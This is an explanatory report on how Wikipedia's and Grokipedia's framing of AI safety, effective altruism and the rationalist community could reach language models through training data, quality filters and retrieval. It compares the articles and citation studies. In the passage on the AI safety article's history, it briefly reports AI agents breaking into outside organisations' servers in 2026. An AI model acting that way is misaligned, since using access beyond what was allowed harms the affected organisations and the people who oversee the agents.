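# How encyclopedia accounts of AI safety pass into language models

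## How encyclopedia text reaches a language model

Language models are computer programs that learn to write by processing very large quantities of text. They run inside chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, and many people now ask a chatbot what they would once have looked up in an encyclopedia. Developers train models on articles from Wikipedia, the online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit, and chatbots with web access can open those articles while they compose a reply. In *For more reliable AI, academics should edit Wikipedia*, Finney and Baleta call Wikipedia "a fundamental training and reference data set" and expect its content, good and bad, to matter more as the use of models grows.

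Wikipedia's critics are alarmed that language models train on it. Elon Musk announced in 2025 that his company xAI was building a rival encyclopedia, Grokipedia. According to The Hill's *Musk says xAI building ‘Grokipedia’ after criticizing Wikipedia*, the White House AI adviser David Sacks complained at the time that left-wing activists controlled Wikipedia's biographies, and that its role as "a trusted source for AI model training" made the problem worse. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that operates the site, responded that Wikipedia "informs; it does not persuade". Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia*, a commentary on Musk's project, argues that if a model takes on the biases of its training text, including Wikipedia's, then an encyclopedia written by that model will have them too.

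All of this depends on the causal claim that an encyclopedia's framing of a subject becomes a model's framing of it. It means that if an article had framed the subject differently and nothing else had changed, the model's answers would have shifted in the same direction. A resemblance between the article and the answers is not enough to establish this, because both may draw on the same sources. Wikipedia's editors work largely from newspapers and scholarly journals, and developers also train models on them.

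### AI safety, effective altruism and the rationalist community

The claim has a particular edge for three movements that attract both admirers and harsh critics.

AI safety is a research field and movement that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Its researchers study accidents, misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. Much of their work is on alignment, which means trying to make systems behave as their designers intend. Others in the field draft standards and press governments for regulation.

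Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. The name dates from 2011, and the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill did much to shape its ideas. Its adherents donate money and choose careers to support causes such as global health, animal welfare and reducing threats to humanity's long-term survival.

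The rationalist community formed around blogs, chiefly LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and Slate Star Codex, now Astral Codex Ten. Its members try to reason better by studying probability and the systematic errors of human judgement. One of their main concerns is the danger from a future superintelligent AI.

These movements share people, money and ideas, but none of them contains the others, so a writer can accurately introduce AI safety in different ways. One account might begin with rationalist blogs and EA donors. Another might begin with the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team of over 100 independent experts included an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries. The two openings would give readers quite different ideas of what AI safety is.

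### Framing

Framing consists of an account's selection, emphasis, association and evaluative wording, as distinct from the truth of its individual facts. Selection is the choice of which facts to include. Emphasis is the prominence they get, such as a place in the opening paragraph, their own heading, or three paragraphs rather than a clause. Association is the mention of particular people, movements and scandals alongside the subject. Evaluative wording is the use of terms that convey praise, blame or doubt, from "pioneering" and "fringe" to the subtler choice between "argues" and "claims".

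Two invented sentences about effective altruism show how far these can move a reader while the facts stay put:

> Effective altruists have directed billions of dollars to charitable causes, and some of their organisations lost a major funder when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in 2022.

> Effective altruism, which the failed cryptocurrency magnate Sam Bankman-Fried bankrolled until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in 2022, commands billions of dollars in charitable money.

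Both sentences include the same facts: the billions, the funder and the bankruptcy. The version that opens with the giving presents the movement as a casualty of FTX. The version that opens with Bankman-Fried defines the movement by its association with him and conveys judgment through the words "failed", "bankrolled" and "commands". A writer could also frame the movement without loaded words, by leaving out either FTX or the donations.

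Even an article's title can frame its subject. Prospect's *Elon Musk versus Wikipedia continues an age-old battle over truth* (2025) points out that Wikipedia has an article on the "Great Replacement conspiracy theory", while Grokipedia has one on the "Great Replacement theory". Similarly, *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a news headline can change how people interpret a fact without changing the fact.

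Both sentences about FTX would pass an ordinary fact-check, so a fact-check does not settle a dispute about framing. A researcher can instead look for framing markers, which are features of an article that anyone can check as present or absent, such as a section on a given controversy or the name of a particular critic in the opening paragraph. Markers are cruder than a careful reading, but two readers who disagree about effective altruism can still agree on whether the section is there.

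### Pretraining, post-training and retrieval

Developers train a language model on a body of text called a corpus. For leading models, the corpus comes from across the internet. Before training, developers clean it, remove duplicates and filter out unwanted material, which is hard to do well at this scale. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the size of the corpus, the number of languages and the weaknesses of filters among the obstacles.

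Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model processes a stretch of the corpus and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that does come next. It adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the penalty smaller next time. Suppose a web page contains the words "Effective altruism is a controversial movement". If the model gives "controversial" a probability of 1% after "Effective altruism is a", the penalty is about 4.6. If it gives the word a probability of 50%, the penalty is about 0.7. The program adjusts the weights to make "controversial" more likely in that position, then continues through the corpus. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says this process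 takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

The penalty applies equally to every token. It covers adjectives as well as dates, and it is also affected by whether a text mentions a scandal in the second sentence or the twentieth. The procedure does not separate what a text reports from how it reports it, which is the basic reason to think that framing could pass from text into a model.

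Pretraining also gives a reason to doubt how much Wikipedia shapes what a model says about effective altruism. A pretrained model can continue a hostile magazine essay in the same hostile style and a LessWrong post in the style of LessWrong, so its output does not express a single opinion of the movement. Whatever Wikipedia contributes is one framing among many, and which one the model produces depends on the context.

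Post-training turns this pretrained model into an assistant and shapes its tone, opinions and refusals. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on chosen examples, such as good answers to typical questions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training makes the ones they prefer more likely. Another kind of reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can verify, mostly in mathematics and code, and has little direct effect on how a model describes a social movement.

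A model's parametric knowledge is the information it can output from its weights alone, without looking anything up. In retrieval, the chatbot turns a user's question into a search query, fetches pages, and gives the model passages from them along with the question. The model then uses those passages to write its reply. Retrieval does not change the weights, so the pages do not become part of the model's parametric knowledge.

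### Three routes from the article to the answer

Encyclopedia text reaches a language model most directly when the articles themselves are in its training corpus. Prospect says that virtually all large language models depend heavily on Wikipedia for training data. Wikipedia's text also appears in other encyclopedias, because its rules allow anyone to use the articles as the template for a new one, a practice known as forking. Prospect counts both Grokipedia and the pro-Russian Ruwiki as forks. A developer who left Wikipedia out of a corpus would therefore probably still include much of its prose.

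Developers can also use Wikipedia as a standard for choosing other pages. A quality filter is a program that decides which web pages enter the corpus, and one way to build it is to show it a set of good pages and have it keep pages that look similar. If the good pages are Wikipedia articles, or pages that Wikipedia cites, the preferences of Wikipedia's editors influence the selection of text they didn't write. This changes the mix of sources in the corpus but doesn't pass on any particular article's framing. The rationalist community, for example, has described itself mostly in blog posts and forum threads, which Wikipedia's editors treat with suspicion as sources, while its critics have often written in newspapers and magazines. Such a filter might keep more of the magazine pieces and fewer of the threads, and the model would then learn about rationalists mainly from outsiders. Whether real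 filters do this would have to be tested, and the answer could differ from one corpus to the next.

The remaining route, retrieval, has the fewest steps. If a chatbot opens the Wikipedia article on effective altruism and summarises it, the article's order, emphasis and adjectives are in the model's context as it writes. The summary may not preserve them, though. The search may return other pages, or return Wikipedia as one of six sources that differ in emphasis, and the model may even out the wording.

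The routes also differ in speed. When an editor rewrites an article's opening paragraph, the change may show up in a retrieved answer within days. The same edit can reach a model through training only after a developer gathers a new corpus and trains a new model on it, and by then other editors may have reversed it. Grokipedia appeared in 2025, so a model with an older corpus can draw on its articles only through retrieval. For newer models, text written by one model may also enter the corpus of the next.

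### Where the training route can break

An article's framing can reach a model's answer through training only if four conditions are all met, and any one of them could fail on its own.

To pass on a distinct framing, the article must frame its subject differently from the rest of the corpus. If Wikipedia describes effective altruism much as the newspapers do, its article may strengthen the newspapers' framing in the model but won't introduce a new one, and researchers could notice its effect only by replacing it with a neutral rewrite. Comparing Wikipedia with Grokipedia, the press and the movements' own publications can show exactly how the texts differ, but not what any model learned from them.

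The text must also enter the corpus with enough weight. How much is enough is hard to define, because an article's share can be measured against the whole corpus or against only the text on its subject. A hypothetical article of 10,000 tokens would make up one billionth of a corpus of 10 trillion. If the corpus held 20 million tokens about effective altruism, the same article would make up one two-thousandth of the text on that subject, or about one part in 670 if the developer trained the model on Wikipedia three times. The share of the subject is more informative, and it suggests that a single article could matter more for an obscure blog than for a movement with extensive press coverage. The evidence for an article's weight comes from records of training data, including published lists of sources, the share of training that each source receives, and descriptions of the filters.

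Including text in a training corpus does not guarantee that it will influence the model. *The Singapore Consensus* treats how pretraining data affects the finished system's behaviour as a matter for future research. The best evidence comes from experiments that train two otherwise identical models, one with the text in its training data and one with a substitute, and then measure the difference. Training-data attribution requires less computation, since it estimates how much a given document affected a given output without a complete retraining. Both methods are far easier to use on small models than on the large ones the public uses, so model size matters when results from one model are applied to another.

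Last, the effect must survive post-training and show in the model's answers. Developers may train an assistant to present several sides of a contested subject and to drop loaded adjectives, which would remove much of the evaluative wording. But they may also train it to answer in an even, informative register close to an encyclopedia's, which could favour the encyclopedia's version over those the model learned from essays and forums. Selection and association seem likelier to survive than adjectives, because an assistant can mention FTX whenever someone asks about effective altruism and still keep a neutral tone.

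Models' answers with web search switched off give the most direct evidence on this last condition. They show the framing a user would see, but on their own they don't show where it came from. Comparing a pretrained model with the assistant that developers made from it narrows down the possible sources, because it separates what post-training added from what was there before.

Retrieval does not require any of these steps in the model's weights, and the evidence for it is different. Researchers can count how often chatbots cite Wikipedia or Grokipedia, which roughly indicates how often the chatbots use the articles. To find out whether an answer also repeats an article's framing, someone has to compare the two texts.

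## What Wikipedia says about AI safety, effective altruism and rationalism

In autumn 2026 the English Wikipedia covered the three movements mainly in five articles: "AI safety", "Existential risk from artificial intelligence", "Effective altruism", "Rationalist community" and "LessWrong". Another article, "TESCREAL", covers a term critics use to group these movements with several others. The AI safety article describes a research field with government backing and a scientific history going back to the 1940s. The articles on the communities that promoted the field describe subcultures, and most of the judgements in them come from magazine and newspaper journalists.

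These articles change often, so any description applies only to a particular copy. The articles on AI safety and existential risk run up to September 2026. Editors checked some references in the effective altruism article that month and some in the LessWrong article in November. The latest events in the rationalist community article date from 2025. The "TESCREAL" article includes an exchange from May 2026.

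### The field of AI safety

The AI safety article opens by defining its subject as "an interdisciplinary field focused on preventing accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" of artificial intelligence. The rest of the lead, Wikipedia's name for an article's introduction, covers alignment, the monitoring of systems, regulation, and the safety institutes that the United States and the United Kingdom set up in 2023. The lead's only criticism comes from the field's own researchers, who fear that safety measures are falling behind AI's capabilities.

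The article then classes bias and surveillance as "current" risks, cyberattacks and bioterrorism as "emerging" ones, and loss of control over future AI as "speculative", a word many people in the field would dispute. It quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared fears about human-level AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and follows this with a reply from Stuart Russell, another computer scientist. It then cites surveys showing that some researchers in the field share the worry. In two surveys of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5% probability to an outcome as bad as human extinction. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, 37% agreed at least weakly that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war.

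The history section starts with a warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1949. It then covers a study by the main American AI association in 2008–09, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), White House workshops in 2016, the British summit of 2023 and the OpenAI agents that broke into outside organisations' servers in 2026. It ends with a non-binding declaration on human control of AI, which leaders and senior officials from 20 countries and the European Union signed in late September 2026. The section does not mention effective altruism, LessWrong or Eliezer Yudkowsky. It includes some organisations with ties to them but leaves out the ties. For example, it credits the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, with $6.5 million in research grants and an influential conference in 2017. The effective altruism article lists the same institute among organisations connected to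 the effective altruism community.

The existential risk article has a similar gap. Its history begins with the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863, continues with Alan Turing and I. J. Good, and then skips from a 2000 essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy to Bostrom's 2014 book. It leaves out Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong between those dates. A footnote in Wikipedia's LessWrong article would support including him. It quotes the journalist Tom Chivers, who wrote in Semafor that fears about AI had "coalesced around" Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's blog.

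The body of both articles names scientists who support the worry, including Stephen Hawking, Russell and, in the existential risk article, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The lead of the existential risk article names only one scientist, Yann LeCun, who is a sceptic. The supporters it mentions are politicians or anonymous "AI experts". Both articles describe LeCun accurately but place him on opposite sides, since the AI safety article mentions him as a signatory of a 2015 open letter that called for research on AI's effects on society.

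### Effective altruism

The effective altruism article begins by describing a movement that "advocates impartially calculating benefits and prioritizing causes to provide the greatest good", and its next sentence gives the definition that proponents use. The first four of the lead's five paragraphs explain what effective altruists do, what they value, which causes they favour and where the movement came from. All the criticism is in the fifth. Some critics think the movement neglects systemic change. The bankruptcy of FTX brought it bad publicity, because Sam Bankman-Fried had been "a major funder of some organisations in effective altruism". Some women in the San Francisco Bay Area have described a culture of sexual misconduct among some participants.

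The body keeps roughly the same order, with history and philosophy first, then a long treatment of causes and methods, and the heaviest criticism at the end. Objections also come up earlier, usually with a reply. For example, two leaders of Charity Navigator, which rates American charities, called weighing one cause against another "elitist", and the philosopher William MacAskill replied that it was more elitist to give to art galleries. The columnist Ross Douthat appears as both a critic and an admirer.

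The passage on FTX is less favorable to the movement. It describes a 2012 lunch at which MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried, then a student, to earn money and give it away. It also reports that Bankman-Fried's fund later granted $13.9 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism, where MacAskill held a board role. An editor at Fortune dismisses Bankman-Fried's professed ideals as "flimflam to justify robbing people". MacAskill condemns what Bankman-Fried did and points to the movement's emphasis on integrity. The longest argument comes from the philosopher Leif Wenar, who holds that Bankman-Fried's conduct followed from the movement's own way of reasoning. The entry then describes a 2023 Time article in which seven women reported misconduct, and includes the Centre's response that it had already banned some of the men.

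Wikipedia's editors often cite the movement's own sources, including its forum and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, for definitions, survey results and sums of money. They cite journals and academic books for philosophy, and Time, The New York Times, The New Yorker and similar outlets for the scandals.

The article names philosophers, wealthy donors, two poker players, an actor and a musician as supporters of effective altruism, but no scientists. It describes the economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster as founders of a deworming charity that grew out of their experiments in Kenya, but does not mention that Kremer shared the 2019 Nobel prize in economics. Mentioning the prize could have made effective altruism look more like a branch of social science.

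### The rationalist community and LessWrong

The lead of the rationalist community article contains almost no criticism. It describes the members' aims in their own terms, as reaching true beliefs and achieving their goals, and calls effective altruism and AI safety "heavily overlapping communities".

The body is much harsher, and most of the criticism comes from journalists. In Bloomberg Businessweek, Ellen Huet wrote that the movement's love of extremes can give "cover for destructive or despicable behavior". Gideon Lewis-Kraus wrote in The New Yorker that rationalists had given "safe harbor" to scientific racism and other repugnant ideas, though he also explained that they think people should refute vile ideas in the open. The article links the pressure of trying to save humanity to mental health crises among several rationalists. Some current and former members call aspects of the community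 cult-like, and Greg Epstein, a religious scholar, thinks the community is not far from being a cult. The article ends with the Zizians, a splinter group that the authorities suspect of involvement in four murders.

The lead of the LessWrong article includes a single sentence on criticism over Roko's basilisk, neoreaction and the Zizians. Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment, posted on LessWrong in 2010, in which a future superintelligent AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help build it. Neoreaction is a political philosophy that rejects democracy and equality in favour of authoritarian rule. Its best-known writer is Curtis Yarvin, who blogged as Mencius Moldbug.

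Further down, the article reports that of the 3,060 people who answered a 2016 survey of LessWrong users, 28 (0.92%) called themselves neoreactionaries and 664 (21.7%) called themselves effective altruists. It also reports that Yudkowsky strongly rejects neoreaction. The lead includes the criticism but not the survey or Yudkowsky's rejection. Passages on the basilisk, neoreaction, fascism and the Zizians take up about a fifth of the article's text. The passage on fascism is based on a 2019 essay in the art journal Third Text that connected the basilisk with a "new configuration of fascist ideology".

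### Framing markers in the five articles

The table shows where each marker appears. For AI safety and existential risk, it covers the lead, the history and the general case for concern, where a reader would expect to learn who promoted the field.

| Framing marker | AI safety | Existential risk | Effective altruism | Rationalist community | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims in the subject's own terms | Lead | Not applicable | Lead | Lead | Body |
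| Endorsement by named scientists | Body | Body | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Roko's basilisk | Absent | Absent | Absent | Body | Lead and body |
| Neoreaction | Absent | Absent | Absent | Body | Lead and body |
| Collapse of FTX | Absent | Absent | Lead and body | Body | Body |
| Comparison to a cult | Absent | Absent | Absent | Body | Body |
| Allegations of sexual misconduct | Absent | Absent | Lead and body | Body | Absent |
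| The term TESCREAL | Absent | Absent | Body | Body | Link only |

The scientists appear only in the articles about AI, and the scandals appear only in the articles about communities. Some of this follows from the subjects. A thought experiment that began on LessWrong belongs in an article on LessWrong, but an encyclopedia can explain AI safety without it. The markers also don't show what an article says about a topic. "Body" under neoreaction stands for a journalist's accusation in one article and for a survey that mostly clears LessWrong in another. Under FTX, the LessWrong entry refers only to an attempt by the exchange's bankruptcy administrators to recover about $5 million from the nonprofit that runs the site.

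The rationalist community and effective altruism articles both refer to AI safety in their leads, and the latter names it as one of the few areas where charities affiliated with the movement are more than a small minority. The AI safety article mentions neither movement in its lead or its history. The articles' subjects do not explain this difference. If models learn associations from these pages, they could describe AI safety as a science when a user asks about the field, and as a rationalist preoccupation when a user asks about rationalists.

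"TESCREAL" links the movements more closely than the other articles discussed here. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres proposed the acronym in 2023 for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, several of which are little-known futurist movements. Gebru and Torres argue that all seven descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and that their followers use the threat of human extinction to justify expensive or harmful projects. Most of the article presents this argument and applies it to figures such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Bankman-Fried.

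The objections come near the end of the article. Ozy Brennan, writing in a magazine linked to effective altruism, complains that Gebru and Torres treat different philosophies as one "monolithic" movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, jokes that he has never met a cosmist but is apparently great friends with them. The philosopher Seth Lazar calls the concept "highly polemical", and Torres replies that polemic is in the eye of the beholder. Readers who get that far will learn that the term is disputed, but the accusation takes up much more of the article than the defence.

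### Older copies

A model learns from whichever copy of an article was online when its developer gathered the corpus, and the wording changes a good deal over the years. One copy of Wikipedia's existential risk article, then titled *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence*, carried a warning from May 2018 that it read like a personal or argumentative essay. Its opening sentence called the risk a "hypothesis" that progress in AI "could someday" lead to extinction. Immediately after came the argument that humans dominate other species because of their brains, so a more intelligent machine might come to dominate humans.

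By February 2024, Wikipedia had changed "hypothesis" to "idea" and dropped "someday". The argument about brains was still near the top, now with a comparison to mountain gorillas, whose survival depends on human goodwill. The next paragraph called the plausibility of such a catastrophe "widely debated".

The autumn 2026 copy opens more cautiously, with "It has been hypothesized", but makes a stronger prediction, that superintelligence "will lead" to extinction or another global catastrophe. The argument about other species has moved from the lead to the body and no longer mentions gorillas. In its place, the lead now covers LeCun's objection, public statements from 2023 and 2025, and an experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in June 2025. A model's training corpus from early 2024 therefore included an article that led with a philosophical argument, whereas one from late 2026 would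 include an article that leads with experts, experiments and politics.

Old wording can also survive inside Wikipedia. The rationalist community article summarises effective altruism in almost the same words as the lead of the effective altruism article, probably because an editor copied an earlier version. The small differences affect the framing. The summary calls Bankman-Fried "a major funder of effective altruism", while the main article now says "some organisations in effective altruism". The summary says the movement's organisations have donated "several hundred million dollars", while the main article says they have directed "billions". For these figures, both articles cite the same page of a 2023 collection of critical essays. A developer who trains a model on all of Wikipedia includes both versions.

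Wikipedia's treatment of the basilisk has softened. An earlier version of its article on LessWrong quoted a critic who worried less about the basilisk than about people who believe they have "transcended conventional morality". A commenter on LessWrong called the quotation "axe-grindy" and complained that it made the article look like an op-ed. Commenters also disputed the article's claim that some readers had suffered nervous breakdowns. The 2026 version omits both the quotation and the claim, and mentions only Yudkowsky's concern that the idea might distress people. Wikipedia's separate article on the basilisk says that others later dismissed the reports of panicked users as exaggerated or inconsequential.

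Another association, between LessWrong and the Zizians, has grown stronger. The Zizians became widely known only in 2025, so a model trained on an older corpus is unlikely to have learned about them from the lead of the LessWrong article. A newer model, however, can still learn from old text. Both older copies of the existential risk article are still online on Wikipedia mirrors, and a developer who crawls the web in 2026 could collect them along with the current version.

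### Complaints about the portrayal

The best-known complaint is *Reliable Sources*, an essay by Tracing Woodgrains about the Wikipedia administrator David Gerard. Woodgrains accuses Gerard of working for years to make the public associate rationalism with neoreaction, and describes the two as distinct groups that did not much like each other. According to Woodgrains, Gerard had little evidence at first, and one of his two main supports was a single sentence in a TechCrunch article, which said that neoreactionaries sometimes "crop-up" on sites such as Hacker News and LessWrong. TechCrunch counted as a reliable source under Wikipedia's rules, so even a brief remark there could be used to support a lasting association between the groups.

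Woodgrains warns readers that the essay comes from a close observer with strong opinions. When it appeared on the effective altruism forum, one commenter objected that the two groups might once have been separate but now mixed in person. The commenter cited Manifest, a forecasting conference popular with rationalists, and an afterparty that Yarvin held around it.

The defence of Wikipedia is that its editors follow what others have published. Its rules require them to represent each view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources and to leave out their own conclusions. An editor who knows from experience that neoreactionaries are rare on LessWrong cannot add that without a published source. If magazines write about rationalists mainly during scandals, the article will contain a lot of scandal. The same rule would explain why Wikipedia's account of AI safety is so different, since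 its sources include research papers, surveys of scientists and government reports.

This defence is stronger now than it would have been when the TechCrunch sentence was the main support. The New Yorker has since written about neoreactionary views among rationalists, and an academic journal has gone much further. The current LessWrong article also includes Yudkowsky's rejection of neoreaction and the survey figure of 0.92%, the two facts a defender of the site would most want in it. Woodgrains's charge is therefore more convincing as a history of how the association got into Wikipedia than as a description of the article in 2026. Some journalists may have picked up the association from Wikipedia, and editors may then have cited those journalists, but showing this would mean tracing individual articles to their sources.

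The rules still leave editors a lot of room to decide which outlets are reliable, which sentence to quote from a long magazine profile, and what goes in the lead. Editors put neoreaction in the introduction to the LessWrong article and the survey figure many paragraphs below it, though no source required that order. Not all of these choices go against the movements. The 2018 warning on the existential risk article was about text that opened with the case for taking the danger seriously, and the AI safety article gives critics very little space.

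Where Wikipedia's editors follow the press, a model could have learned the same framing of rationalists from newspapers. Wikipedia's own contribution would come mostly from its editors' own choices, such as the order of the facts, what the lead includes, and the decision to cover AI safety and the rationalists largely separately.

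## How Grokipedia's text differs from Wikipedia's

Grokipedia covers many of the same subjects as Wikipedia, but a language model, xAI's Grok, writes or adapts its articles, and no community of editors debates what belongs in an article's lead. The size and kind of the differences between the two encyclopedias matter to anyone tracing a model's framing back to its source, because an answer that matches only one of them is a clue to where the framing came from. When the two agree, there is no way to tell from a chatbot's answer which one it came from.

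### Origins and operation

Grokipedia grew out of a conversation between Musk and David Sacks at a conference in September 2025. Musk explained that Grok built its knowledge of the world from Wikipedia and other sources, and Sacks suggested publishing the result as "Grokipedia". On 29 September, Sacks complained on X about Wikipedia's left-wing editors. Musk first announced the project in his reply, according to Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipedia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025).

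When Grokipedia opened on 27 October 2025, it had 885,279 articles, while the English Wikipedia had more than 7 million, according to Castanet's *Elon Musk launches Grokipedia to compete with online encyclopedia Wikipedia*. Musk told the All-In podcast that Grok had started with a million of Wikipedia's most popular entries, changed them, and added material from elsewhere on the internet (Espinosa Wang, 2026, *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*). xAI has not published the instructions it gave Grok for this work.

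Readers cannot edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. Grok also changes articles on its own. Version 0.2 came out in November 2025, and by early 2026 the site had more than 5.6 million articles. A major rewrite followed in mid-March. Guyot (2026), in *Grokipedia ne répond plus*, wrote in August that no article seemed to have changed since 24 April and that xAI had offered no explanation. Grok began checking articles and handling suggestions again in September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), and version 0.3 appeared at the end of that month. Articles on fast-moving subjects such as AI safety therefore stayed as they were in April for most of the spring and summer.

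### Copied and rewritten articles

Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, compared 883,858 Grokipedia articles, nearly the whole site at launch, with Wikipedia's text from the same week. Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's data business, but did this study independently of it.

About 56% of the articles ended with a notice crediting Wikipedia under its Creative Commons licence. To find out how close the texts were, Triedman and Mantzarlis cut each article into overlapping passages of 250 tokens and ran them through an embedding model. Such a model turns a passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives passages with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors *a* and *b*, the measure of closeness is their cosine similarity:

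> similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and is near 0 when they have nothing in common. Articles with the notice had an average similarity of 0.90 to their Wikipedia counterparts, and those without it averaged 0.77. Triedman and Mantzarlis give these as 90% and 77%, but neither figure is a percentage of copied words, since two articles written independently about the same power station would also score well above zero.

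The notice only roughly indicates which articles were copied. Grokipedia's article on the Mejia power station in India lacked it but repeated Wikipedia's sentences, including the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996". As a group, though, the articles without the notice differed enough from those with it to suggest that xAI gave Grok different instructions for them. They were also much longer, with a median outline about 4.6 times as long as Wikipedia's.

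Grok rewrote some kinds of articles more often than others. In a sample of 30,000 articles, those that Wikipedia rated highest for quality were much more likely to lack the notice, while most short, unfinished ones had it. Most articles on science, computing and internet culture also had it, but most on biography, politics, society, and philosophy and religion did not. Triedman and Mantzarlis also found that 93% of 2,056 articles on Wikipedia's list of controversial topics lacked the notice, compared with 44% of all Grokipedia articles. The controversial articles had an average similarity to Wikipedia's text of 0.73, compared with 0.82 for the rest.

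*Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026) reports a compatible result from a statistical model of the launch version. The number of references in a Wikipedia article was the best predictor of whether Grok would rewrite it. Frequent reverts, in which one editor undoes another's change, also made rewriting more likely. Grok was less likely to rewrite heavily read pages once the model allowed for these factors. Hadad and colleagues counted every article with the notice as copied and all others as rewritten, so cases like the power station make their figures somewhat less accurate.

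Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025), in *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, took the 20,000 most-edited Wikipedia pages and found Grokipedia counterparts for 17,790 of them. In their April 2026 revision, the Grokipedia articles fall into two groups, one close to Wikipedia in meaning and style and the other sharply different. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, summarise the split as about one third close and two thirds substantially rewritten. That is more rewriting than Triedman and Mantzarlis found across the whole site, as one would expect from a sample of heavily edited pages.

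A Grokipedia article that nearly copies Wikipedia's adds no new framing to a training corpus, and developers who remove duplicates may discard it. They are more likely to keep a rewritten article, so Grokipedia's influence on later models would come disproportionately from the articles Grok changed the most.

However, similarity scores reveal little about framing. Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, give an example from the biographies of Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio. Wikipedia states that in 2019 he signed a bill prohibiting abortion after a fetal heartbeat is detected. Grokipedia reports the same event but starts the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Those words would make little difference to the vector of a 250-token passage. Triedman and Mantzarlis acknowledge that their method can miss single-word changes and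 shifts between active and passive verbs.

Averaging similarity scores across an article can hide a large change to one passage. Suppose an article has 40 passages, 39 of which score 0.95. A completely new lead that scores 0.55 would lower the average only to 0.94, even though the lead is the part most people read. A low score can also mislead, because wording can change a lot while the framing stays nearly the same. For example, Grokipedia's article on the actress Ellen David turned a long sentence listing her films into a readable summary and a table.

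The launch figures may not describe the site today. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) found that the average length of 1,394 articles on politicians fell from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. But Mehdizadeh and colleagues followed 69 articles from November 2025 to September 2026 and found that the typical article's length barely changed. Those articles were on the subjects that Wikipedia's editors revise most, and Grok may have treated them differently. The November copies may also date from after the switch to version 0.2.

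Wikipedia has also been changing, partly in response to Grokipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues describe a study by Leung and Strumpf of 1.4 million Wikipedia biographies, in which pages with a Grokipedia counterpart afterwards received more views and more human editing. Editing rose most where the two versions differed most. Any comparison made in late 2026 therefore uses texts that have already affected each other.

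### What the articles cite

Citations show whose accounts an encyclopedia relies on, and they are easier to measure than framing. Two of the studies counted citations in detail, using different classification systems.

| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia's editors rate "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Citations to sources they rate "generally unreliable" | 2.9% | 5.4% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
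| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% | Triedman and Mantzarlis |
| Citations to news and journalism | 43.5% | 30.9% | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |
| Citations to academic work | about 27% | about 10% | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |
| Average number of citations per 1,000 words | 34.0 | 21.8 | Mehdizadeh and colleagues |

Triedman and Mantzarlis checked citations against a list of Wikipedia editors' judgements of 880 frequently discussed websites. Among Grokipedia articles without the Wikipedia notice, 11.7% cited at least one blacklisted site, compared with 0.9% of the matching Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither, but these are tiny numbers for an encyclopedia of Grokipedia's size.

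Wikipedia's editors discourage one another from citing sites they rate badly, so using their ratings to compare Wikipedia with Grokipedia is somewhat circular. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with scores that combine ratings from outside experts. Highly rated sites received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's, a gap in the same direction as in the first comparison. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations.

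Mehdizadeh and colleagues classified sources by the kind of institution behind them, regardless of quality. They took 1,000 pairs of articles, as they stood in September 2026, from among Wikipedia's most revised and had a language model sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight categories. A second model agreed with it on 82% of a test sample. On 50 citations where the models disagreed, two human coders agreed with each other only 30% of the time. Opinion and journalism were especially hard to tell apart.

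Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia had 2.7 times the share of citations to NGOs and think tanks and 4.9 times the share to user-generated content, such as posts, forum comments and personal blogs. Academic sources made up a smaller share of its citations in all four broad subject areas. In history and society the share was 14%, against Wikipedia's 36%, and in science and technology it was 25%, against 35%.

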